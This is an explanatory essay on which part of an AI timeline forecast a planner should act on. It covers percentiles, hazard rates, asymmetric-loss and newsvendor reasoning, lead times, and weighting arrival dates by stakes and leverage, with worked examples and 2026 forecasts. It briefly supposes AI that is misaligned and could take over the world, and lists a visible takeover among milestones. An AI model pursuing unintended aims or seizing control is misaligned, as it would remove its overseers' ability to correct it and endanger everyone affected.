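# Choosing which part of an AI timeline forecast to plan by

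## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Governments, companies, funders and researchers use these forecasts to decide how soon a safety measure has to work and whether a slow project is worth starting. Careful forecasters spread probability over many possible dates, usually across several decades, and reserve some for the chance that the event never happens. People who have to plan tend to use only one year from the forecast, most often the median. Which year they should use depends on the decision, and for some decisions no single year is enough.

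*Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in 2026, gives Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving within three years, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance within a hundred years. So he can tell a minister both that transformative AI will probably not arrive within three years and that the chance it will is too high to ignore. He compares anyone who ignores that chance to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

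Ord suspects that much of the disagreement between "short" and "long" timelines comes from people who may share the same forecast but focus on different parts of it. People worried about catastrophe talk about the next few years because so much is at stake then, while more conservative voices talk about the 2030s and 2040s because more of the probability lies there.

### Percentile, median, mode and hazard rate

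A *timeline distribution* gives a probability for each possible arrival date of a milestone, and a probability that it never arrives. The *milestone* is an event, such as the full automation of AI research, and must be defined precisely enough that people could put a date on it. A *quantile*, or *percentile*, is the date by which the milestone has a given chance of arriving. In Ord's forecast, the 10th percentile is three years away and the 90th is a hundred. The *median* is the 50th percentile. The *mode* is the most likely date, which in AI forecasts usually falls before the median.

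The most likely year in a forecast can differ from the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is known for expecting advanced AI early. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces his distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 90th percentile is somewhere after 2050. Similarly, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the well-known scenario *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepares for arrival in the most likely term, the next one, is therefore preparing for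 something Kokotajlo thinks will probably not happen.

In conversation, people rarely say which number from their forecast they mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on this habit, guesses that most speakers have the median in mind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The note shows that the mean, which many listeners would try first, fails because any chance that AGI never arrives makes it infinite or undefined, though one could average over only the cases in which AGI does arrive. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which makes their timelines sound shorter.

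The *hazard rate* is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. It differs from the probability that a forecaster assigns to that year in advance. Suppose a forecaster today gives 50% to arrival before 2035 and 5% to arrival during 2035. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2035, the hazard rate for that year is 5% out of the remaining 50%, or 10%.

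### Why the forecasts lean towards late dates

In almost every published timeline, the probability of arrival rises steeply in the near future, peaks, and then declines slowly over decades. Forethought's essay reviews a collection of leading estimates from 2023, in all of which the 10th and 90th percentiles were at least 50 years apart. Forecasts have this shape partly because the arrival date cannot be earlier than today but has no upper limit.

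The rest comes from how forecasters get from a trend to a date, and one published calculation makes this easy to follow. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of what they call an Automated Coder: an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their simplest method follows "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and five months for the quantity "uplift minus one" to double. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The answer is May 2028. (His considered forecast drew on more than this sum and came out some months earlier.)

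Suppose he has the doubling time wrong by a factor of two and does not know in which direction. If it is really two and a half months, the Automated Coder comes about 11 months sooner. If it is really ten months, it comes 21 months later. The same proportional error in the doubling time can therefore delay the date by more than it can bring it forward. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the general point in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that when something grows exponentially, small differences in how fast it accelerates become very large differences in when things happen.

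The milestone may also arrive later because it is harder to reach than people think. Nobody knows what uplift, or what score on any test, corresponds to it. Wars, chip shortages and bans would mostly delay it too.

### Forecasts as of late 2026

The largest recent survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May the institute asked its standing panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people with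 exceptional records at predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. (They were also among those who most underrated the last eighteen months of progress, as Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).)

In April, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a narrower forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He put the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%, about twice his earlier figure. He added that his guesses shift a good deal when he reconsiders them.

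The newest numbers date from November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that most of the speed-up was due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Within days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought forward forecasts that were less than three months old. The forecasts cover two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. All of the forecasters now think the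 first will probably arrive in 2027, and each gives the second between a 35% and 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and still says that a plan that needs more time than that is a bad plan. Ord makes the same pair of statements, but with a much lower number.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
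|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | The three dates assume arrival before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | The same |
| Ord, Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years | None |
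| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit under 30% by the end of 2028 | None given |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Halstead, same source | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | The same |
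| Lifland, same source | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 | The same |
| All authors, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| All authors, same source | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 | None given |

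### Different milestones

The forecasts in the table range from 2027 to 2050, but much of that gap exists because they are about different things, so it overstates how much the experts disagree. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master one occupation, in which results are fairly quick to check and the employer is an AI company. The panel's AGI has to master every mainly non-physical occupation, within a limit on cost, and then most of a panel of experts has to agree that it has done so. Reaching that agreement could itself add years, because people already disagree about whether current systems count as AGI.

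The panel provides the clearest evidence because the same forecasters gave dates for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. In the same weeks, the same experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century at all. The experts' two medians can therefore be 20 years apart without any disagreement among them.

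There are more milestones to choose from than the table shows. Mowshowitz lists several that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover. These could be months or years apart.

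The length of the gaps is in real dispute. The AI Futures forecasters expect an AI that can do all AI research to produce one that can do everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines doubt exactly this link. They think that going from a superhuman researcher to a system that beats experts in every field needs data from outside AI research, and that better research can't eliminate the time it takes to collect. Tadepalli argues that METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research has no bearing on this second step. This limited point seems right, since a person who believed in the data bottleneck in October had no new reason to drop the belief in November.

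So definitions do not explain all the differences in the table. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is in one respect a harder milestone than the panel's AGI, because it has to beat the top experts rather than the 90th percentile of professionals. Yet the AI Futures group gives it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median expert on the panel gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered six months before METR's estimate came out, and some because of the assumption of no deliberate slowdown. Most of it is probably disagreement about what happens after AI research is automated.

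Forecasts can differ even when they share a milestone, a model and a publication date. In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder lay about two years apart. Their 10th percentiles were within five months of each other, while their 90th percentiles ranged from 2030 to 2070. At least in this small group, the forecasters disagreed far more about how late the milestone might arrive than about how early. A planner who needs only the early percentile therefore faces less disagreement than the medians suggest.

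### Vague milestones and crisp ones

One reader of Ord's essay asked for more sharply defined milestones. Ord had described the threshold he cares about by examples: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The reader objected that these are three different events and that each is vague. Nobody knows how to test whether AI "could" take over, and people might argue for years over whether it already can. It is also unclear how to tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed. The reader said that milestones like these become less useful just as they come close, which is the same problem Ord had pointed out with the term AGI.

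Ord granted that his examples are vague and might happen at different times, but he defended them as suited to the forecast's purpose. He wants to know by when his work must have had its effect, for instance by when researchers need to have solved alignment or governments need to have paused development. If he had used a checkable milestone, such as the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs, he would have needed a second forecast, of how that date relates to the deadline. A precise definition also draws attention to the cases near its threshold. The date for 99% depends on the hardest few jobs to replace, and some of those may stay with humans because the law requires a responsible person or because clients like dealing with one, which has no bearing on whether alignment research is finished in time.

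Ord has the stronger argument about what to plan for, since even an exact date for the wrong event is of little use. But the reader's complaint still holds, because nobody can score a forecast of a vague event or agree in advance on what to do when it happens. A planner can use both a vague milestone that captures what the plan is for and a crisp one that people can watch, along with an explicit guess at the time between them. The guess will be rough, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that both milestones arrive at the same time.

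### Conditional and outright percentages

Two of the conditions in the table change the numbers enough that a planner has to undo them first. The panel's dates hold only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the outright chance of arrival by some date, multiply the chance that it arrives before 2100 by the chance that, if so, it has arrived by that date. For the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert:

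- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

This expert's outright median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not, is therefore later than 2050. It is the date with a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 50%. That chance is midway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the outright median at about 2057 or 2058. The outright 90th percentile does not fall in this century.

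These products are also approximate because the institute took the median answer to each question separately, and the expert in the middle on one question may be at the extreme on another. Suppose three experts give 95%, 80% and 40% for arrival before 2100 and, in the same order, 20%, 50% and 80% for arrival by 2050 if it comes at all. Multiplying the two median answers gives 40%, but multiplying each expert's own answers gives 19%, 40% and 32%, whose median is 32%. Doing the calculation properly would require the individual answers. The 20%, 40% and 60% are still good enough for most planning, and much better than assuming a 50% chance of arrival by 2050.

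The other condition is the speed of development. In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by a certain date if there is no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent arrival by then. The overall chance is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. A hospital or a city government has no influence over the pace of AI and should plan by the 35%. A legislature deciding whether to impose the slowdown should use the 50%, because that is the risk if it does nothing. Using the 35% would be circular, because that figure already includes the chance of the slowdown it is deciding on.

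### The running example

The calculations in the following sections need a complete distribution. Few forecasters publish one in a form that fits on a page, so the calculations use one invented for illustration, which is not anyone's forecast. It covers the number of years from the start of 2027 until whichever milestone matters for the decision at hand.

The distribution is *lognormal*, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It suits forecasts in which people are unsure of the speed by some factor, as in the coding-uplift sum, because it treats "three times sooner" and "three times later" alike. Two numbers fix it. The median is 9 years, and the spread, written σ (sigma), is 1.16. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

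P(arrival within *t*) = Φ( ln(*t* / 9) / 1.16 ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the standard bell curve's running total, which any spreadsheet can supply. For three years, ln(3/9) is −1.10. Dividing by 1.16 gives −0.95, and Φ of that is 17%. The chance that the wait exceeds 27 years, three times the median, is also 17%. The chance of arrival within five years is 31%.

| Percentile | Years from the start of 2027 | Calendar date |
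|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.0 | Start of 2029 |
| 25th | 4.1 | Early 2031 |
| 50th (median) | 9.0 | Start of 2036 |
| 75th | 19.7 | Late 2046 |
| 90th | 39.8 | Late 2066 |

The mode is 2.3 years away, in spring 2029, and the chance of arrival by then is only 12%. The mean is 17.6 years away, in 2044, close to the 72nd percentile. The mode, the median (2036) and the mean are all reasonable one-number answers to "When will it come?", and they span fifteen years even though they come from the same forecast.

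The hazard rate starts at about 3% in the first year, climbs to between 8% and 9% in the fourth, and then slowly falls to about 7% in the tenth year and 5% in the twenty-first. Because the rate falls, someone who sees five years pass without an arrival, and learns nothing else in that time, still faces a median wait of about nine years. Those five years have ruled out the fastest timelines, so the ones that remain are slower.

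A lognormal curve is a simplification that gives no probability to the milestone never arriving. It reaches 98% after a century and keeps rising towards 100%. Adding a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives means multiplying every cumulative probability by 0.9. This moves the 10th percentile from 2.0 years to 2.2 and the median from 9 years to 10.6, while the 90th percentile goes from 40 years to having no date. A planner who works from an early percentile can therefore nearly ignore the question of whether AI might stall for good, but anyone who works from a late percentile has to answer it first.

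## How the costs of being early and late determine the percentile

Whether a planner should use an early percentile or a late one depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a ministry wants a unit that can respond when an AI system causes serious harm, and must choose a *readiness date* by which the unit should be working. If the milestone arrives before that date, the country has no working unit until then, at a cost of *a* per year. If the milestone arrives later, the ministry pays for staff and equipment it does not need yet, at a cost of *b* per year. These two costs define a *loss function*, a rule that gives the total cost for each combination of readiness date and arrival date.

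With this loss function, the readiness date with the lowest expected loss is the one by which the milestone has a b/(a + b) chance of having arrived. Expected loss is the average loss over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities. If a year of lateness causes nine times as much loss as a year of earliness, b/(a + b) is one tenth, and the ministry should plan by the 10th percentile.

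### The shopkeeper's version

Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A shopkeeper buys newspapers at 50p, sells them at £2, and throws away any left at the end of the day. The method in lecture notes from Seoul National University is to consider one more copy at a time. Each extra copy earns £1.50 if it sells and loses 50p if it doesn't. The first few copies are almost certain to sell, but the chance falls as the order grows. The shopkeeper should stop when the next copy has a 25% chance of selling, because the expected gain (25% of £1.50) and the expected loss (75% of 50p) are then both 37.5p. That order is the 75th percentile of demand. In general, the percentile is the profit on a sale divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on an unsold copy.

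The ministry chooses how many years to wait, much as the shopkeeper chooses how many newspapers to order. Demand is the number of years until the milestone arrives. Each year the ministry waits after the arrival is like an unsold newspaper and costs *a*. Each year of upkeep it could have avoided by waiting longer is like a missed sale and costs *b*. The shopkeeper's formula then gives b/(a + b).

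### The calculus and the running example

Let *d* be the readiness date, f(t) the probability density of arrival at time *t*, and F(t) the chance of arrival by then. The expected loss is

E(d) = a ∫₀ᵈ (d − t) f(t) dt + b ∫ᵈ^∞ (t − d) f(t) dt.

The first integral runs over arrivals before *d* and the second over arrivals after it. Differentiating gives

E′(d) = a F(d) − b (1 − F(d)),

which is zero when F(d) = b/(a + b). The second derivative, (a + b) f(d), is positive, so this is a minimum. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, go through the same steps and add that the method works for a distribution of any shape. The planner draws the cumulative curve, finds the height b/(a + b) on it and reads off the date.

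The table applies the rule to the running example. It gives losses in units of *b*, so a loss of 10 equals the cost of ten years of early upkeep.

| Cost of a late year ÷ cost of an early year | Percentile | Best readiness date | Expected loss at that date | Expected loss if ready at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 9.0 years (start of 2036) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 25th | 4.1 years (early 2031) | 15.3 | 18.0 |
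| 9 | 10th | 2.0 years (start of 2029) | 16.3 | 31.9 |
| 99 | 1st | 0.6 years (August 2027) | 17.2 | 242 |

When being a year late is three times as bad as being a year early, planning by the median raises the expected loss only about 17% above the minimum. At a ratio of nine it nearly doubles the loss, and at 99 the loss is fourteen times as large. Nobody can put a precise figure on the harm of a year without an emergency unit, but a rough estimate of the ratio is usually enough. If the true ratio is nine and the ministry guesses three, it will be ready at 4.1 years instead of 2.0, and its expected loss will be 17.9 instead of 16.3, about 10% more.

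The costs do not have to be the same every year. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves that a percentile is the right target for a wider family of loss functions, in which some years count for more than others, provided that the weights apply equally to lateness and earliness. For example, a planner who discounts later costs at the same rate for both mistakes ends up with the same percentile. Discounting also fixes a technical problem, which is that any chance of the milestone never arriving would otherwise make the expected cost of upkeep infinite, whatever date the ministry picks.

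Outside this family, b/(a + b) no longer gives the exact percentile. If each additional year of lateness is worse than the one before, the formula gives a date that is too late. If the stakes depend on when AI arrives, the planner also has to weight the arrival dates before using the formula.

### How the rule developed

*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces this kind of solution back at least to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth was working out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. The version closest to emergency planning came from Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. They wrote it at a logistics conference at the RAND Corporation, and their "inventories" could include reserves of manpower and stand-by devices.

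Some earlier writers had chosen an acceptable probability of running out of stock and calculated how much stock to hold from that. Arrow and colleagues objected that any such probability depends on "some implicit evaluations of the damage" that running out would do, and they wanted the damage stated openly. The same applies to AI plans, because a planner who works from percentile *p* is implicitly judging a year of being late to be (1 − p)/p times as bad as a year of being early. At the 5th percentile, that is 19 times as bad. At the median, the two are equally bad, so anyone who plans an emergency unit by the median is treating a year without it as no worse than a year of paying for it too soon, which few people would defend if asked.

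Arrow and colleagues also saw a use for working backwards outside business, where people can estimate damage only roughly but can check an estimate by looking at the probability it implies. If a ministry guesses that *a* is 99 times *b* but is unwilling to be ready by August 2027, it has probably guessed too high or has costs that the simple rule leaves out.

Granger introduced the idea to forecasting in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969 (Granger 2001). Forecasters had generally assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low. Granger thought this unlikely in economics and management, and suggested adding a constant to the forecast to allow for unequal costs. In the running example with a = 9b, this would mean planning for a date seven years before the median.

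But that margin can't be carried over to other forecasts. Christoffersen and Diebold showed that the right adjustment depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the running example had the same median but half the spread (σ = 0.58), its 10th percentile would be 4.3 years away, and the margin would shrink from 7.0 years to 4.7. A planner should therefore choose the percentile first and calculate the number of years from it.

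*Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) used the same minimisation to estimate percentiles from data. The 10th percentile of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total penalty when overshooting a number is penalised nine times as heavily as undershooting it by the same amount. The paper extended this method to percentiles that depend on other variables, which cannot be found just by sorting the data.

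### When lateness costs a fixed amount

Some failures are just as bad however late the preparation is. If thieves copy the files that make up a powerful AI model because security was not ready when the milestone arrived, better security six months later does not get the files back. Let *L* be the cost of such a loss. The expected loss is now

E(d) = L F(d) + b ∫ᵈ^∞ (t − d) f(t) dt,

and its derivative is L f(d) − b (1 − F(d)). Setting this to zero gives

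f(d) / (1 − F(d)) = b/L.

The left-hand side is the hazard rate. Being ready for another year costs *b* and removes an expected loss of *L* times the hazard rate. Waiting is therefore better while the hazard rate is below b/L, and being ready is better once it rises above b/L. A date at which the hazard rate *falls* through b/L also solves the equation, but planning for that date locally maximizes the expected loss.

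Arrow and colleagues had both kinds of penalty in a single equation, a fixed sum for running out and a further sum for each missing item. The equivalent for readiness dates is

L f(d) + a F(d) = b (1 − F(d)).

This reduces to the percentile rule when L = 0 and to the hazard condition when a = 0. In the running example, a = 3b with no fixed loss gives a readiness date of 4.1 years. Adding a fixed loss equal to only five years of upkeep brings the date forward to 2.8 years.

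Weather forecasters use the same reasoning for decisions about a single day. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a model in which a user can pay *C* for protection or risk losing *L*, and should pay when the chance of bad weather is above C/L. Studies of real users have put this ratio at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

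In the running example, the hazard rate peaks at 8.9% a year about three and a half years in. (This is the rate at a single moment; the chance over the whole fourth year is slightly lower.) If b/L is above 8.9%, being ready is never worthwhile. Someone with the road gritters' ratio would therefore never prepare, whereas an orchard owner would be ready before the end of 2027.

The hazard condition only compares one moment with the next, so it can mislead a planner whose preparation has to keep running. In the running example, the hazard falls after 2030, but upkeep costs may continue for decades. If the ministry cannot disband its unit, preparing is better than doing nothing only if *L* is more than about 17 years of upkeep, which means b/L is below 5.8%. If b/L is between 5.8% and 8.9%, the unit is worth having only if it is temporary.

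| Fixed loss *L*, in years of upkeep | b/L | If the unit must run until arrival | If the ministry can stand it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Ready by March 2027 | Same start |
| 20 | 5% | Ready by October 2027 | Same start, stand down in 2051 |
| 12.5 | 8% | Never | Ready from late 2028 to late 2034 |
| 10 | 10% | Never | Never |

If the loss equals 12.5 years of upkeep, the ministry should rent or borrow capacity for about six years and build nothing permanent. It could not have reached that answer by choosing a percentile. However, the hazard condition depends more than the percentile rule on the exact shape of the curve, which is a disadvantage when planners do not trust the probabilities.

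### Lead time

The readiness date is when the preparation has to work, but the planner has to decide today when to start. *Lead time* is the time between starting a piece of work and its taking effect, so the latest start is the readiness date minus the lead time. Arrow and colleagues do the same for a shop, placing the order earlier by the "pipeline time" between ordering and delivery and leaving the stock target unchanged.

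Work that takes five years should start by the beginning of 2031 if a = b. It should have started by early 2026 if a = 3b, and by the beginning of 2024 if a = 9b. So for much of the possible slow work on AI, the latest start date has already passed, even though the median is nine years away.

It is tempting to conclude that such work is now pointless, but missing the best readiness date is not the same as being too late. Under the percentile rule, the expected loss rises with each further month of delay, so if the work is worth doing at all, the best time to start is now. To decide whether it is worth doing, the planner needs the chance of finishing in time, which is 1 − F(lead time). For work that starts at the beginning of 2027, the running example gives:

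- three-year work: 1 − F(3) = 83%
- five-year work: 1 − F(5) = 69%

If the work is worth *V* when it is finished in time and nothing otherwise, a five-year project is worth starting when 0.69 × *V* is more than its cost, which means *V* must be at least 1.44 times the cost. Many projects would meet that threshold, and it is lower if the work keeps some of its value after the milestone arrives.

By the same calculation, doing five years of work in three raises the chance of finishing in time from 69% to 83%. Starting a year late lowers it from 69% to 64%, and taking seven years instead of five, as a large public project might, lowers it from 69% to 59%. A manager who can pay to shorten the work can compare the cost with the gain in probability multiplied by *V*.

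### When one number is enough

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a planner scores each option by multiplying the probability of each possible arrival date by how well the option would turn out if AI arrived on that date, then adding up the results. This generally requires the whole distribution. A single number from the distribution is enough only when the shape of the loss function makes the rest irrelevant to the choice.

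Two forecasts can have the same percentile but call for different decisions. Take the running example and a second forecast with a constant hazard rate of 5.2% a year. Both have a 10th percentile of 2.0 years, so a planner with a = 9b would choose the same date under either. Suppose instead that the loss is fixed, that b/L is 7% and that the ministry can stand its unit down. The unit is then worth having from spring 2028 to summer 2038 under the running example, but never under the second forecast, because the hazard rate stays below 7%. If a report gave only the 10th percentile, the ministry could not tell these cases apart.

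The best-known case in which one number does suffice is *certainty equivalence*, meaning that the planner can act as if the uncertain quantity were certain to equal its mean. It holds when the cost is the square of the error. For a readiness date *d* and an arrival date T with mean μ, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(d − T)²] = (d − μ)² + Var(T).

The planner's choice affects only the first part, which is smallest at d = μ. The variance makes the outcome worse on average but doesn't affect the decision. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits the general result, which covers a series of decisions, to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. Theil's 1957 paper, *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a planner who ignores uncertainty in this way takes the same first step as one who works out the full strategy.

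In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) explained why the assumption of squared costs had appealed to him. He and three colleagues wanted a rule for planning a factory's production without knowing its future sales, and the full problem was too hard to compute. With squared costs, they needed only the expected sales. He described the answer as optimal in the simplified world of the assumptions and, at best, satisfactory in the real one.

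The simplification works badly for AI timelines. If the ministry planned by the mean of the running example, it would have its unit working in 2044, and there is a 72% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The date is so late because, under the squared-error rule, being 40 years early is sixteen times as bad as being 10 years early, and just as bad as being 40 years late.

How much a planner loses by using the mean depends on the costs of being early and late. The lecture note *Certainty equivalence* (2024) proves that when the cost is the distance between plan and outcome, planning by the mean costs at most three times as much as the best plan. In the running example with a = b, it costs 15.5, about 17% more than the minimum of 13.3. The proof does not cover unequal costs, and with a = 9b, planning by the mean costs 77, nearly five times the minimum.

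The econometrician Francis Diebold (2014) calls the separation of forecasting from deciding "very special", since it fails whenever the costs are lopsided. He wonders why economists still study forecasts for lopsided costs without a particular decision in view, and suggests they may hope that forecasting first and deciding afterwards comes close enough. Judging by the ministry's figures, it sometimes does, as with the median when a = 3b, but it sometimes fails badly.

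A forecaster cannot choose the percentile for the planner. *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, by Granger and Machina, explains that how good a forecast is for someone depends on that person's preferences, opportunities and constraints. A forecast for many different planners should therefore give probabilities, and Richardson measured how much this helps using forecasts of rain five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast was of no use to anyone whose ratio of protection cost to loss was below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. When the same forecasting centre gave probabilities and each user acted at their own threshold, every user did better than with the yes-or-no forecast.

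## Weighting arrival dates by what is at stake and what can be changed

The percentile formula treats a year without preparations as equally harmful whenever AI arrives. Many people who work on AI risk think early arrival would be far more dangerous, because engineers and governments would have less time to prepare. A planner who agrees should multiply the probability of each arrival date by what is at stake on that date, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%. The planner then reads the percentile from this new distribution, called the *stakes-weighted distribution*, instead of the original.

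### A worked example

We can divide the running example into four quarters, each with a 25% chance of containing the arrival date. The risks in the table are invented for illustration.

| AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before early 2031 | 30% | 7.5% | 58% |
| Early 2031 to the end of 2035 | 15% | 3.75% | 29% |
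| 2036 to late 2046 | 5% | 1.25% | 10% |
| After late 2046 | 2% | 0.5% | 4% |

The total risk of catastrophe is 13%, and the earliest quarter of arrival dates contributes 7.5 percentage points of it. The halfway point, 6.5 points, lies 87% of the way through that quarter, at the 22nd percentile of arrival dates, which falls in summer 2030. Half the risk therefore comes from arrivals before summer 2030, more than five years before the median arrival date at the start of 2036.

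Delaney makes the same point in *What timelines to act on*, a list of reasons for planning around earlier or later dates. Delaney guesses that for someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall, the median catastrophe might come with an arrival date at about the 20th percentile of their forecast.

To use these weights in the readiness formula, let w(t) be the stakes if AI arrives at time *t*. The weighted chance of arrival by date *d* is

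G(d) = ∫₀ᵈ w(t) f(t) dt / ∫₀^∞ w(t) f(t) dt,

and the best readiness date is where G(d) = b/(a + b). This is exact when the stakes scale the cost of being early as well as the cost of being late. Usually they don't, because a year of unneeded upkeep costs the same however dangerous AI later proves to be. If only the cost of lateness scales, the condition becomes

a G(d) = b (1 − F(d)),

where *a* is now the cost of a late year averaged over all arrival dates. The table gives the answers in years from the start of 2027.

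| Average cost of a late year ÷ cost of an early year | No weighting | Both costs scale with risk | Only lateness scales with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The simple weighted percentile is close enough when being late is much worse than being early. When the two mistakes are about equally bad, it gives a date nearly two years too early, so the planner should use the longer condition.

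### When the risk is high at every date

Some dangers are beyond anyone's power to change, so a planner also needs to consider *leverage*, which is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if AI arrived at a given date. If disaster is almost certain after an early arrival, a little more work on that case would achieve almost nothing.

A common way to model this is to assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If *p* is the chance of success and *x* is the amount of effort, then

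p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and dp/dx = p(1 − p).

An extra unit of effort helps most when *p* is 50%, where the slope is 0.25. At 2% or 98%, the slope is about a thirteenth of that.

With the risks in the first table, weighting by p(1 − p) instead of by risk moves the median just from the 22nd percentile to the 24th. But a pessimist might put the chance of *success* at only 2% for the earliest quarter, then 5%, 15% and 30% for the next three.

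| AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe | Share of total risk | Share of what effort can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before early 2031 | 98% | 28% | 5% |
| Early 2031 to the end of 2035 | 95% | 27% | 12% |
| 2036 to late 2046 | 85% | 24% | 32% |
| After late 2046 | 70% | 20% | 52% |

Weighting by risk puts the pessimist's median arrival date at 2034, the 45th percentile of their original forecast. Weighting by leverage moves it to 2047, the 76th percentile, because most of the winnable cases have late dates. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs". In card games, outs are the cards that could still win the hand.

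Two people can agree about when AI will arrive, care only about preventing catastrophe, and still have good reason to plan for dates sixteen years apart. But the pessimist's answer depends heavily on small probabilities. Raising the chance of success in the earliest quarter from 2% to 10% raises that quarter's share of what effort can change from 5% to 19%.

### One published set of weights

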